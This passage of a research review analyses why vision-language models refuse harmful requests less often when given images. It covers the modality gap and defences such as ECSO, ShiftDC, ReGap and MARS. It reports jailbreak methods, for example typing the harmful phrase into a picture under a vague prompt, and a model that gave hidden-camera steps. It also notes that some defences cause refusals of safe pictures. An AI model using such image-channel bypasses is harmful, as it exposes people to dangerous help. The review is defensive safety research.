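
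Even a small amount of this training could matter. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than half a percent of the computing time Meta reports for each model, but Zong and colleagues restored much of LLaVA's refusal with a similarly small share of safety data.

Safety training could make the model refuse by changing only the new layers. In the invented example, it would push the cross-attention output from (3, −2) towards a vector with a positive second component whenever the request was harmful. This would move the hidden state back over the boundary, and the backbone would refuse. Freezing the backbone would have preserved the boundary, but the safety training would have made it work with images.

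Meta's reward model, which scores possible answers, may also have helped. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta built it from its text reward model and kept the text model's weights frozen because this generally made the judgments more accurate. Preferences for safe answers that the text model had learned could then have influenced training on images.

Meta also removed sexual and violent pictures from the pre-training data, which could have had the opposite effect. Removing them reduces the chance that the model learns to produce such material, but it may make the model worse at recognising it in a user's image.

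Safety training weakens the evidence from the 90B model much more than the evidence from the 11B model. It could explain why the 90B model was no safer on text than on images, but it cannot easily explain why the 11B model was less safe with images, because training on harmful image requests should have narrowed that gap.

Size may matter too. The 90B model has larger cross-attention layers and a larger backbone, which may recognise more harmful requests in any form. With only two models, the effects of size and design are hard to separate.

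For a direct comparison, a researcher would first give Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision the same harmful text. Their answers should match if the backbones are identical and the new layers are inactive. The researcher would then give Llama 3.2 Vision that text with a blank image, and with unrelated pictures. Any rise in ASR would come from the added layers and the image, without the uncertainty of written descriptions. Zhu and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1, so their results do not include the first step.

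To test whether the design or the safety training preserves refusal, a developer could train two sets of cross-attention layers for the same frozen backbone, one with safety examples and one without. If the model trained without safety examples refused as often with images as with text, that would suggest the design preserves refusal. If only the model trained with them did, that would suggest the safety training is responsible.

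With gated cross-attention, unlike with a projector, a researcher could also multiply everything the new layers add by a factor s and raise s gradually from 0 to 1. At s = 0, the model is the original backbone reading the request as text, and at s = 1 it is the finished multimodal model. Measuring refusal at each step would show how strong the image signal can get before the model stops refusing. The intermediate settings would be unfamiliar to the model, so the researcher would also need to check that it still answered harmless questions sensibly.

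## Are image inputs outside what safety training covered?

Images reach the backbone as vectors that lie far from those of any word. When Yang and colleagues trained projectors to bring image vectors closer to word vectors, the average rate of unsafe answers fell by 5.6 to 24.3 points in three models. Unfamiliar vectors therefore seem to explain part of the safety loss with images. Many tests also make the input unfamiliar in another way, by moving the harmful words from the text into the picture.

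### Unfamiliar vectors and unfamiliar harm

However a user words a written request, the backbone receives it as a sequence of vectors from a finite vocabulary table. An image projector isn't limited to that table and can output any vector of the right size. LLaVA-1.5's projector adds 576 vectors for each image.

An image can also make a request harmful in a way that safety training did not cover. If a user shares a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the object in it, the written question is harmless on its own. A model that refuses written requests for bomb-making instructions may never have learned to consider the question and the picture together. Making the image vectors more like text vectors would not necessarily fix this.

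Researchers can test whether adding an image is enough to weaken safety by putting all the harm in the text and pairing it with a harmless picture. The VLSafe benchmark does this with 1,110 harmful questions that a model can answer without looking at the picture. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024) tested five vision-language models on these questions, with and without the pictures. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. All five models gave harmless answers nearly 100% of the time without the pictures, but with them, all except Qwen-VL-Chat did so only about 20% of the time.

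The weights and the harmful text were the same in both conditions, so the pictures caused the difference. But the model may have learned to treat a picture as a cue to answer, because questions with pictures almost always get helpful answers in image training. The difference would then come from a change in the weights that shows only when there is a picture, rather than from the format of the vectors.

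*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that blank images can act as a cue that changes how often models refuse. The effect depended on the image's colour and number of pixels, and it raised refusal in some model versions and lowered it in others. It persisted when the prompt told the model to ignore the image, and it also appeared when the prompt said an image was attached but none was. The distance between image vectors and text cannot explain that last result, because without an image there are no image vectors.

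### Replacing image vectors with word vectors

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, argue that image vectors get past refusal mainly because they are outliers among the word vectors on which the backbone was aligned. To test this, they replaced each image vector v with the vector e of the vocabulary token closest to it in direction:

v → eₜ, where t is the token with the highest cos(v, eₜ)

The backbone then received only vectors from its own embedding table. The results table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on SPA-VL Harm, a test set of harmful image-and-text requests, and on 100 random requests from VLSafe.

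| Model | SPA-VL, original | SPA-VL, replaced | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat 7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 15 | 7 |

The rate fell in every case, although the drop for InternLM-XComposer on VLSafe amounts to only eight requests.

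The replacement may destroy the picture's meaning, and a model that can no longer tell what a picture shows may give a vague answer, which a judge would score as safe. Ding and colleagues give examples in which offensive pictures turned into related harmful words, so some of the meaning survived. They do not measure how much, though they could have asked the models ordinary questions about the replaced pictures to find out.

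This objection is weaker for VLSafe, because its written questions are harmful even without the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe answers still fell from 78 to 40. However, a long string of stray words might have confused the model into giving useless answers rather than refusals, and counting refusals separately would have helped rule that out.

Even after the replacement, LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of unsafe answers was far above the near-zero rate that Gou and colleagues found without pictures. Although the two rates came from different judges, roughly half of the picture's effect seems to have remained. One possible reason is that the whole sequence was still unusual. Each vector belonged to a real word, but people rarely put hundreds of unconnected words before a question.

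### Measuring the modality gap

Researchers call the distance between a model's representations of images and of text the modality gap. Yang and colleagues measured it with the modality integration rate (MIR), which adds up the distances at all layers and takes the logarithm:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

Before comparing the vectors, they drop outliers and rescale each layer so that its text vectors have an average length of 1. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, treats the image vectors and text vectors as two clouds of points and compares their centres and spreads:

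FID = ‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_vΣ_t)^½)

Here μ is a cloud's average vector, Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes the spread, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If image values average 3 and text values average 0, with the same spread, the distance is 9.

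Yang and colleagues say they analysed five models but name only four: two versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. They compared each model's gap with how often it gave unsafe answers to the harmful HADES prompts with pictures from the web. The correlation was 0.71, so models with larger gaps tended to be less safe.

They also measured the gap after pretraining, when developers train the projector on captions and keep the backbone frozen. The gap at that point correlated with the finished models' unsafe rates (0.78) and with their final gaps (0.93). Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap emerges in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. It does exist by the end of pretraining, but an untrained projector's output would probably be no closer to text, so pretraining may fail to close the gap rather than create it.

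With only five models, a correlation of 0.71 or stronger would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The models also differ in their training data and projectors. A poorly trained model could have both a large gap and weak refusal without the gap causing the weak refusal.

### Training a projector to narrow the gap

Yang and colleagues then changed the gap themselves. During pretraining, they added a penalty to the usual caption loss:

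total loss = caption loss + α × (1/mn) Σₐ Σᵦ ‖vₐ − tᵦ‖²

The penalty is the average squared distance between the m image vectors and the n text vectors of the same example. The factor α keeps the penalty about the same size as the caption loss. This penalty is used instead of MIR because computing MIR at every step would be slow and numerically unstable.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares two versions of the same model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. Both had the same backbone and the same later fine-tuning with LoRA, so the differences between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 cannot explain the result. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. In FigStep, the image shows the harmful request as written text, and the text prompt is harmless.

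| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, optimised pictures | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| HADES, web pictures | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written phrases | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both together | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
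| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

LLaVA's largest improvement, 16.3 points, was on web pictures, where the penalty undid 39% of the increase over Vicuna, compared with 15% on average. The penalty helped LLaVA most when a harmful prompt came with an ordinary picture and hardly at all on FigStep, where the harmful content is in the picture. This is as expected if the penalty fixes the problem caused by the input format but not the model's handling of harmful content in pictures. ShareGPT4V fits this pattern less well, because the penalty also lowered its FigStep rate, from 46.9% to 35.1%.

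The penalty only slightly lowered LLaVA's average score on ten image benchmarks, from 49.6 to 48.5, so the model did not become safer by losing its ability to understand images. On web pictures, applying the penalty at the input left an unsafe rate of 52.0%, compared with between 63.2% and 67% when it was applied in deeper layers or during fine-tuning. Using only some of the 576 image vectors also worked less well than using all of them.

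However, the penalty does not turn image vectors into word vectors. If t̄ is the average of an example's text vectors, then for any image vector v

(1/n) Σᵦ ‖v − tᵦ‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + a constant

The penalty therefore pulls every image vector towards the same average, which may not be close to any actual word. If the penalty works by making the input more familiar, then moving image vectors into the same general region as text must help, even if they don't match any vocabulary entry.

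The penalty might also reduce forgetting. Fine-tuning changes LLaVA's backbone, which may need to change less if the image vectors already resemble text. Testing both versions of LLaVA on text alone would show whether the penalty reduces forgetting, but the text-only figures are for Vicuna. Reduced forgetting cannot explain MiniGPT-4's improvement with the penalty if Vicuna stayed frozen.

Including refusals in the projector's training can make a model refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues trained only the projector, which connects the image encoder to the backbone, using 200 pairs of harmless and harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. On the benchmark's other harmful requests, the average refusal rate of four models rose from 38% to 71%. The adapted backbones could therefore still refuse many requests with images. But the training may have taught the projector to steer the model towards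 refusing instead of making images more familiar. Scores on MMBench, a test of general image understanding, also fell by about 10%.

### The same request as text and as an image

A model might answer a harmful request that includes an image because it misread the image and missed the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and an image version. The table gives refusal rates as percentages. The last column gives the share of non-refusing answers to the image version that GPT-5.4-mini judged to have fully or partly addressed the harmful request.

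| Model | Refused as text | Refused with image | Answers that addressed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 83.05 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 97.67 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 95.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | not reported |

Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points in the four open models. Few of their answers to the image requests were off topic, whereas most should have been if misreading were the cause. In one example, the picture contained a phrase about installing hidden cameras in private spaces, and the text asked for steps to perform the activity in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL repeated the phrase and gave the steps, so it had read the picture correctly.

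GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash had also classified nearly all the pairs as having the same intent. This check may be weaker than it sounds, because the judges may not have seen the images. The published instructions tell the judge that it will see the text prompt and "the text part" of the image prompt. In the hidden-camera example, that part does not name the activity, so a judge would need the picture to determine whether the two requests matched.

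The check on the answers avoids this problem. LLaVA-NeXT fully addressed the request in only 25% of the answers checked and partly addressed it in another 68.75%. But the model's percentages probably come from a sample smaller than the 933 requests it failed to refuse, because they are all multiples of one sixteenth and 933 is not divisible by 16.

A model may also address a harmful request without recognising the harm. Gou and colleagues tested recognition separately by asking models to classify 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B as safe or unsafe. LLaVA was right more than 95% of the time, and adding the pictures made little difference. Images had made LLaVA more likely to write harmful answers, but had not removed its ability to recognise harm in a written answer.

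The size of the drop in refusal is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of image requests and LLaVA-NeXT 29.15%, without any added defence. Those figures cover only 772 of the 972 requests, but the smaller set cannot explain why LLaVA-1.5's rate was 0.62% in one result and 25.39% in the other, because it refused six requests in the full set and 196 in the smaller one. The judge or the settings must have differed. If LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate on text requests stayed the same, the 29.15% figure would nearly eliminate its drop.

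Moving the harmful phrase into the picture also makes the written request less direct. A model might refuse a direct request to install hidden cameras but answer one to perform "this activity", even with no image involved. A researcher could test for this by keeping the indirect wording and typing the phrase below it instead of putting it in a picture. If the model still refused less often with the picture, that difference would be due to the image.

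Meta's published recipe indicates that it kept the backbone of Llama 3.2 Vision frozen. If so, overwritten weights cannot explain the model's 27-point drop. Because the model uses cross-attention, any unfamiliarity would have to arise in the hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues found a shift between text and image inputs along the direction that matters for refusal. MIR does not measure movement in that direction. They estimated a refusal boundary for each kind of input and measured the share of harmful requests that fell beyond it. The share was 88.99% with text and 51.85% with images for Llama 3.2 Vision, and 91.56% with text and 42.59% with images for Qwen2.5-VL. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* proposes counteracting such a shift in the hidden states.

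### Replacing the picture with a caption

If the image format is the problem, describing the picture in words should restore refusal. Gou and colleagues built a defence, ECSO, on this idea. The model answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption that keeps the details relevant to the question and answers again using the caption instead of the picture.

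They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on eight kinds of harmful request from MM-SafetyBench, using pictures that combined a generated scene with a written phrase. The share of harmless answers rose from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper prints 32.1% as the starting average, but its eight category scores average 48.8%, which also matches its reported gain of 37.6 points.)

The final rate was higher than the 81.9% for the same model on text-only versions of the requests, so something besides the caption also helped. Gou and colleagues attribute the extra safety to their prompt, which told the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". That instruction could have improved the answers even without a caption.

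Another of their tests suggests that the instruction, the caption and the second attempt mattered more than removing the picture. On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate by 71.3 points to 91.8%. When the researchers left the image vectors in the input beside the caption, the rate was still 85.6%. Removing the picture therefore added only 6.2 of the 71.3 points, although Gou and colleagues conclude that it is the key to safer answers. The effect was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

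A caption can also raise the harmless rate by leaving out the harmful content. In one published example, the caption copied a phrase about hacking into someone's bank account, and in another it changed "bank account" to "computer". Both captions kept the harmful request, and the model refused both times. But when the pictures were generated scenes with no written phrase, LLaVA's answers were harmless 85.0% of the time even before captioning, so many of those pictures probably did not convey the harmful request. A higher harmless rate with captions therefore suggests that an adapted model can still refuse harmful content in text, but it does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of changes in the content. The written descriptions in the SafeMT study have the same limitation.

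Other researchers have found smaller benefits from ECSO. Ding and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5 7B by refusal phrases and found that ECSO lowered its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench only from 84.46% to 72.44%. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own version, the model's refusal rate fell from 25.39% to 15.69%, and its harmless rate barely changed, from 61.40% to 62.00%. Their caption prompt asked for objects, scenes, colours and actions but didn't include the user's question, so the captions could easily omit the harmful phrase at the bottom of the picture and give the model no reason to refuse.

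## Can refusal be restored without changing the weights?

Researchers have made adapted models refuse many more harmful image requests by changing only their hidden states, not their weights. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, one correction cut the attack success rate with images from 82.1% to 17.1%. The correction would not have worked if the weights had lost the ability to produce refusals, so the adapted model must still have some of that ability. We can't tell from this result how much of the backbone's original refusal survived, because researchers measure the recovery against the adapted model rather than the original backbone.

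The argument also depends on how the correction works. A strong enough push along the refusal direction will make almost any model refuse, even when the request is harmless. A push that garbles the output also lowers the attack success rate, since a garbled answer is rarely harmful. To provide convincing evidence of recovery, a correction must leave answers to harmless requests intact and do more than insert refusal into the hidden state.

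### Moving hidden states back towards text

Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), an early method from Liu and colleagues, treats the hidden state of an image request as a text-like state plus an unwanted shift. To estimate the shift, CMRM also runs the request as text alone and with a meaningless image. It then computes

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the hidden state with the real image, h_t the one with text alone, and h_c the one with the meaningless image. The factor α sets the strength. Since the meaningless image carries no visual information, adding h_t − h_c should undo the effect of having an image at all and keep what the real picture shows. (A later formula in the preprint subtracts this difference instead, which would move the state away from text and is presumably a misprint.)

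CMRM corrects the representation of the last input token at every layer. One version computes the difference separately for each request. Another, which takes less compute, finds the main direction of the difference across a set of sample requests and uses it for every input. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama 3.1 8B judged unsafe on VLSafe, whose written questions are harmful even without the picture.

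| Model | With picture | Text only | Picture, shared correction | Picture, per-request correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.53 | 1.91 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.80 | 0.68 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 4.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |

In the 7B LLaVA model, the per-request correction removed about 98% of the increase that the picture had caused. It reduced the model's ability only slightly. The score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about pictures, fell from 79.2 to 77.3, and accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

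Liu and colleagues found that a correction strength of α = 1 worked well across models, while α = 2 moved the hidden states well outside their usual range and made the answers worse. The choice of layers also mattered, at least for LLaVA, where the unsafe rate was 4.32% after correcting all 32 layers and 16.94% after correcting only layers 5 to 24.

CMRM might work partly by pushing the model toward refusal. Liu and colleagues estimated the shift largely from harmful requests, which LLaVA usually refused as text alone but often answered when an image was included. The difference between the hidden states in these two cases therefore includes the difference between refusing and answering, as well as the image's other effects.

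Some of the results look like an overshoot of this kind. After correction, ShareGPT4V was safer with pictures than on text alone. So was LLaVA-1.5 7B on a set of jailbreak prompts, where its unsafe rate was 12.73% on text alone, 21.52% with pictures, and 4.55% with pictures after the per-request correction. If CMRM only removed the image's effect, the unsafe rate should not fall below the rate for text.

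### Removing the part that makes a request look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, investigated which part of the shift makes models less safe. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4. On text-only requests, with captions in place of pictures, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. On the same requests with pictures, accuracy fell to about 60%, mainly because the classifiers labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as safe.

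This error was larger when the models failed to refuse. Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the shift caused by a picture and the direction from harmful to harmless text. It was above 0.7 for requests that got past refusal and below 0.2 for those the model still refused. Blank pictures also moved the hidden states towards the harmless side, so the shift does not depend entirely on what a picture shows.

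Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only this component. Let s be the average hidden state of harmless text requests minus that of harmful ones, and let m be the hidden state with the picture minus the hidden state with a caption in its place. ShiftDC computes

corrected state = state with picture − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

Suppose a hidden state has two components, the first measuring how harmful the request looks and the second carrying visual detail. The state is (2, 0) with a caption and (1, 4) with the picture, so the shift is (−1, 4). ShiftDC removes the −1 and keeps the 4, which gives (2, 4). The request now looks as harmful as it did with the caption, and the visual detail is unchanged.

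Zou and colleagues tested five models on MM-SafetyBench and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates for pictures of a written phrase and for pictures that combine a phrase with a generated scene.

| Model | Text | Phrase | Phrase, corrected | Phrase and scene | Phrase and scene, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.2 | 69.3 | 39.7 | 70.5 | 43.6 |
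| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 35.2 | 60.5 | 32.1 | 58.4 | 34.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 52.7 | 72.0 | 43.3 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 46.6 | 69.0 | 41.7 | 69.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 49.2 | 74.4 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 46.1 |

Every corrected rate is below the rate for text. ShiftDC copies the harmfulness signal from a captioned version of the request, which may be easier to refuse than the benchmark's text version. ECSO, which answers from a caption instead of the picture, also lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate on phrase pictures to 43.0%, below its text rate. Much of ShiftDC's benefit may therefore come from putting the request into words.

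ShiftDC keeps more of the model's ability than captioning does. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 30.5 to 30.4 with ShiftDC and to 25.4 with ECSO. ShiftDC also increased the share of harmless requests that the models classified as unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of three datasets.

These results suggest that the model's later layers still produce a refusal once its hidden state marks a request as harmful. Because the signal comes from the caption, the results do not show that the earlier layers can recognize harm from the picture itself.

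Zou and colleagues think the model mistakes harmful requests for safe ones. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes instead that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. It measures how far an image shifts the model's hidden state along a line from the average for refused requests to the average for successful jailbreaks. The second account fits Gou and colleagues' finding that LLaVA could still classify its own harmful answers correctly when it saw the pictures. Both accounts imply that an image can stop a model from using a refusal ability it still has.

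### Subtracting drift without adding refusal

ShiftDC moves the hidden state along almost the same direction that controls refusal, so it may work simply by adding refusal. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, by Guo and colleagues, describes a correction that avoids this objection by leaving the refusal component alone and removing part of the other changes that images and sound typically cause.

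They studied three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. At each layer, they first estimated a refusal direction from harmful text requests in AdvBench:

r = average hidden state of refused requests − average hidden state of answered requests

Both groups consist of harmful requests, so r captures the difference between refusing and answering rather than between harmful and harmless topics.

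To find the drift, they took 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench, which presents each request in many combinations of text, image, audio and video. The raw drift is the average difference between the multimodal and text versions:

g_raw = average of (multimodal hidden state − text hidden state)

They then removed the part of the drift that lies along r:

g = g_raw − (g_raw · r / ‖r‖²) r

The remaining vector g is perpendicular to r, so moving a hidden state along g does not change its position along r.

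Each request now has two coordinates. Its projection on r measures how strongly the hidden state leans towards refusal, and its projection on g measures how far the request has drifted from text. Image-only requests drifted furthest in the published plot for MiniCPM-o.

Guo and colleagues next tested whether drift makes refusal less reliable. They grouped harmful requests by amount of drift and measured how well r separated refused requests from answered ones within each group. They used the silhouette coefficient, which compares each request's distance from requests with the same outcome to its distance from those with the other outcome. A score near 1 means the refused and answered requests are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

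In all three models, separation fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. The failure therefore involves more than harmful requests all moving across the refusal boundary by the same amount along r. Such a uniform shift would leave the groups equally far apart, and moving the boundary would fix the problem. When the groups overlap, no single boundary along r can separate them.

This is still only a correlation, since image-only requests might differ from others in ways besides their drift. To test the cause, the researchers subtracted the drift from the hidden states at every layer while the model read the input:

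h′ = h − λg

The ASR generally fell as the strength λ rose. In Qwen3-Omni, the refused and answered requests also became easier to separate.

The invented example above shows how this differs from ShiftDC. The picture changed the hidden state from (2, 0) to (1, 4), so the raw drift is (−1, 4). If r points along the first component, g is (0, 4). Subtracting half of g from (1, 4) gives (1, 2). The refusal coordinate is still 1, whereas ShiftDC would have raised it to 2.

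The correction leaves the refusal coordinate unchanged at the layer where it acts, so any increase in refusal has to develop as later layers process the corrected state. Guo and colleagues applied a small correction to the earlier layers and compared the refusal coordinate in later layers with its value in an uncorrected run. The coordinate rose in the middle and late layers for harmful requests, especially those the model had originally answered. It hardly changed for harmless requests. A correction that itself added refusal would probably have affected both kinds of request.

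They also tried adding r directly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this produced more refusal than any version of drift correction, cutting the average ASR on Omni-SafetyBench from 65.7% to 3.3%. But it also made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions, and accuracy on the audio benchmark MMAU fell from 66.0% to 15.0%.

Orthogonality only partly resolves the objection, because g could still contain some of the difference between refusing and answering. The formula removes a single direction at each layer, but refusal may depend on several, and the researchers estimated g from harmful requests only. The estimate of r may also be imprecise, because AdvBench requests are so blunt that a well-trained model answers few of them.

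Estimating the drift from harmless requests would test this, and so would subtracting random vectors of the same length. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of how models refuse unanswerable questions about pictures, used random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels as controls. Guo and colleagues report no such controls.

### Results for images, audio and video

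A fixed correction strength, λ, creates a trade-off. Small values sometimes improved performance on harmless tasks, but large ones removed information the model needed. Guo and colleagues therefore built an adaptive method, ReGap, which starts with a weak trial correction. If the refusal coordinate then rises past a threshold, ReGap applies a stronger correction. Otherwise, it applies a weaker one. The table gives attack success rates before and after ReGap. The first five rows come from Omni-SafetyBench.

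| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 82.1 → 17.1 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 83.8 → 48.5 |
| Audio | 56.6 → 8.9 | 57.6 → 14.2 | 20.8 → 8.8 |
| Audio and text | 48.8 → 25.8 | 35.2 → 16.6 | 22.4 → 14.1 |
| Image, audio and text | 43.0 → 25.8 | 24.0 → 9.1 | 12.6 → 11.8 |
| Video | 65.6 → 34.0 | 72.6 → 63.0 | 74.4 → 12.0 |
| AudioJailBench | 49.6 → 17.0 | 45.6 → 9.2 | 26.4 → 16.9 |
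| MM-SafetyBench | 76.8 → 14.2 | 69.8 → 65.4 | 58.1 → 36.3 |

Every rate fell, but MiniCPM-o's fell by 55.8 points on the images in Omni-SafetyBench and by only 4.4 on MM-SafetyBench, which also uses images. The researchers had set the thresholds on Omni-SafetyBench, and for MiniCPM-o the weaker image correction has a strength of zero, so ReGap would have left any MM-SafetyBench requests below the threshold unchanged. If most of them fell below it, the small drop would be due to the threshold and wouldn't show that MiniCPM-o cannot refuse those requests. Adding r directly lowered its rate on MM-SafetyBench to 23.6%.

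MiniCPM-o's improvement on audio with text is harder to explain. Its attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%, even though nearly all harmful requests would have received no correction under the published settings. ReGap reportedly identified 99% of them as needing the stronger correction, which has a published strength of 0.00, compared with −0.10 for the weaker one. Either the published settings are wrong or something other than subtracting drift caused the improvement.

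The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because Omni-SafetyBench calculates ASR only from answers that show the model understood the request. This prevents irrelevant answers from counting as refusals, but the before and after rates may cover different sets of requests, and the published results don't report how many answers each rate is based on. The judge, GPT-5-mini, seems reliable, as it agreed with human labels on 95.8% of a sample of 550 answers.

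ReGap preserved ability on ordinary tasks. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy rose slightly on all three general benchmarks, for example from 66.0% to 66.8% on MMAU. This is partly because ReGap separates harmful requests from harmless ones with 91.6% to 100% accuracy and applies little correction to the harmless ones. The benchmarks also lack harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, so ReGap could cause over-refusal that these tests would miss.

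A low attack success rate (ASR) can come with a severe loss of general ability. When Guo and colleagues ran their own version of ShiftDC on Qwen2.5-Omni, the ASR on audio fell from 56.6% to 1.0%, but accuracy on MMAU fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. They describe ShiftDC's output in such cases as unstable or meaningless. Zou and colleagues developed ShiftDC for images. Qwen2.5-Omni kept most of its general ability with image inputs, so the problem may come from extending the method to audio.

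### Refusal directions from text also work on images

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini found more evidence that text and image requests share a refusal direction. They computed the direction from 100 malicious written instructions and 100 harmless ones, keeping only the malicious ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while strengthening each hidden state's component along that direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, even though the direction came only from text.

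At some layers, however, it made the models refuse nearly everything. At one layer of Gemma 3, the refusal rate for safe pictures was 96.4%. The researchers traced this to a component that all pictures share, which happened to point towards refusal.

Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), first subtracts that shared component, which it estimates by averaging the hidden states that randomly coloured images produce. It then pushes a hidden state towards refusal only if what remains already points that way. It limits the push using the distance to the averages for refused and answered text. The table gives refusal rates on ViSU, a set of safe and unsafe pictures, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

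| Model | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe pictures, MARS | Safe pictures, MARS | MMMU | MMMU, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 50.8 | 38.2 |

Because MARS adds refusal directly, the gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe pictures is better evidence than the higher rate on unsafe pictures alone. MARS pushes only inputs that already lean towards refusal after the subtraction, so the models must have represented some of the difference between safe and unsafe pictures along a direction learned from text. Without the subtraction, the gap disappeared, and Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe pictures and 99.2% of safe ones.

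The same direction also helped with video. On a set of unsafe videos with innocuous questions, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, though InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Similarly, Guo and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each type of input in their three models and found that the directions were closely aligned, especially at the final layer.

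The MARS and ShiftDC results on pictures can both be right, although they appear to conflict. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (MARS) measure where an image input lies and report that pictures lean towards refusal. Zou and colleagues (ShiftDC) measure how far an image input has moved from its own captioned version and report that pictures make requests look safer. An image input can lean towards refusal, but less strongly than the same request in words. The two groups also studied different models and kinds of request.

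MARS also made InternVL 3.5 refuse 10.3% of safe pictures, up from 0.5%, and lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU by 12.6 points.

### Which refusal comes back?

Undoing an image's effect can bring back only the refusal that the adapted model still shows on text, so any text-side loss remains.

Zou and colleagues describe ShiftDC as restoring the backbone's safety and argue that image training does little damage to refusal of text. But they report text results only for the adapted models, not for the original backbones, and other researchers have measured losses on text of more than 40 points. Guo and colleagues also leave the text backbones out of their comparison. Their models might have learned some of their refusal during multimodal training, so the correction might be recovering refusal that the backbone never had.

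Steering can also strengthen refusal that was weak to begin with. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused only 33% of the malicious written instructions that D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini used, and almost none of their harmful image requests. MARS raised the model's refusal rate by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on ViSU. These gains could come from amplifying what remains of the backbone's refusal, and we can't tell from their size how much refusal image training had removed.

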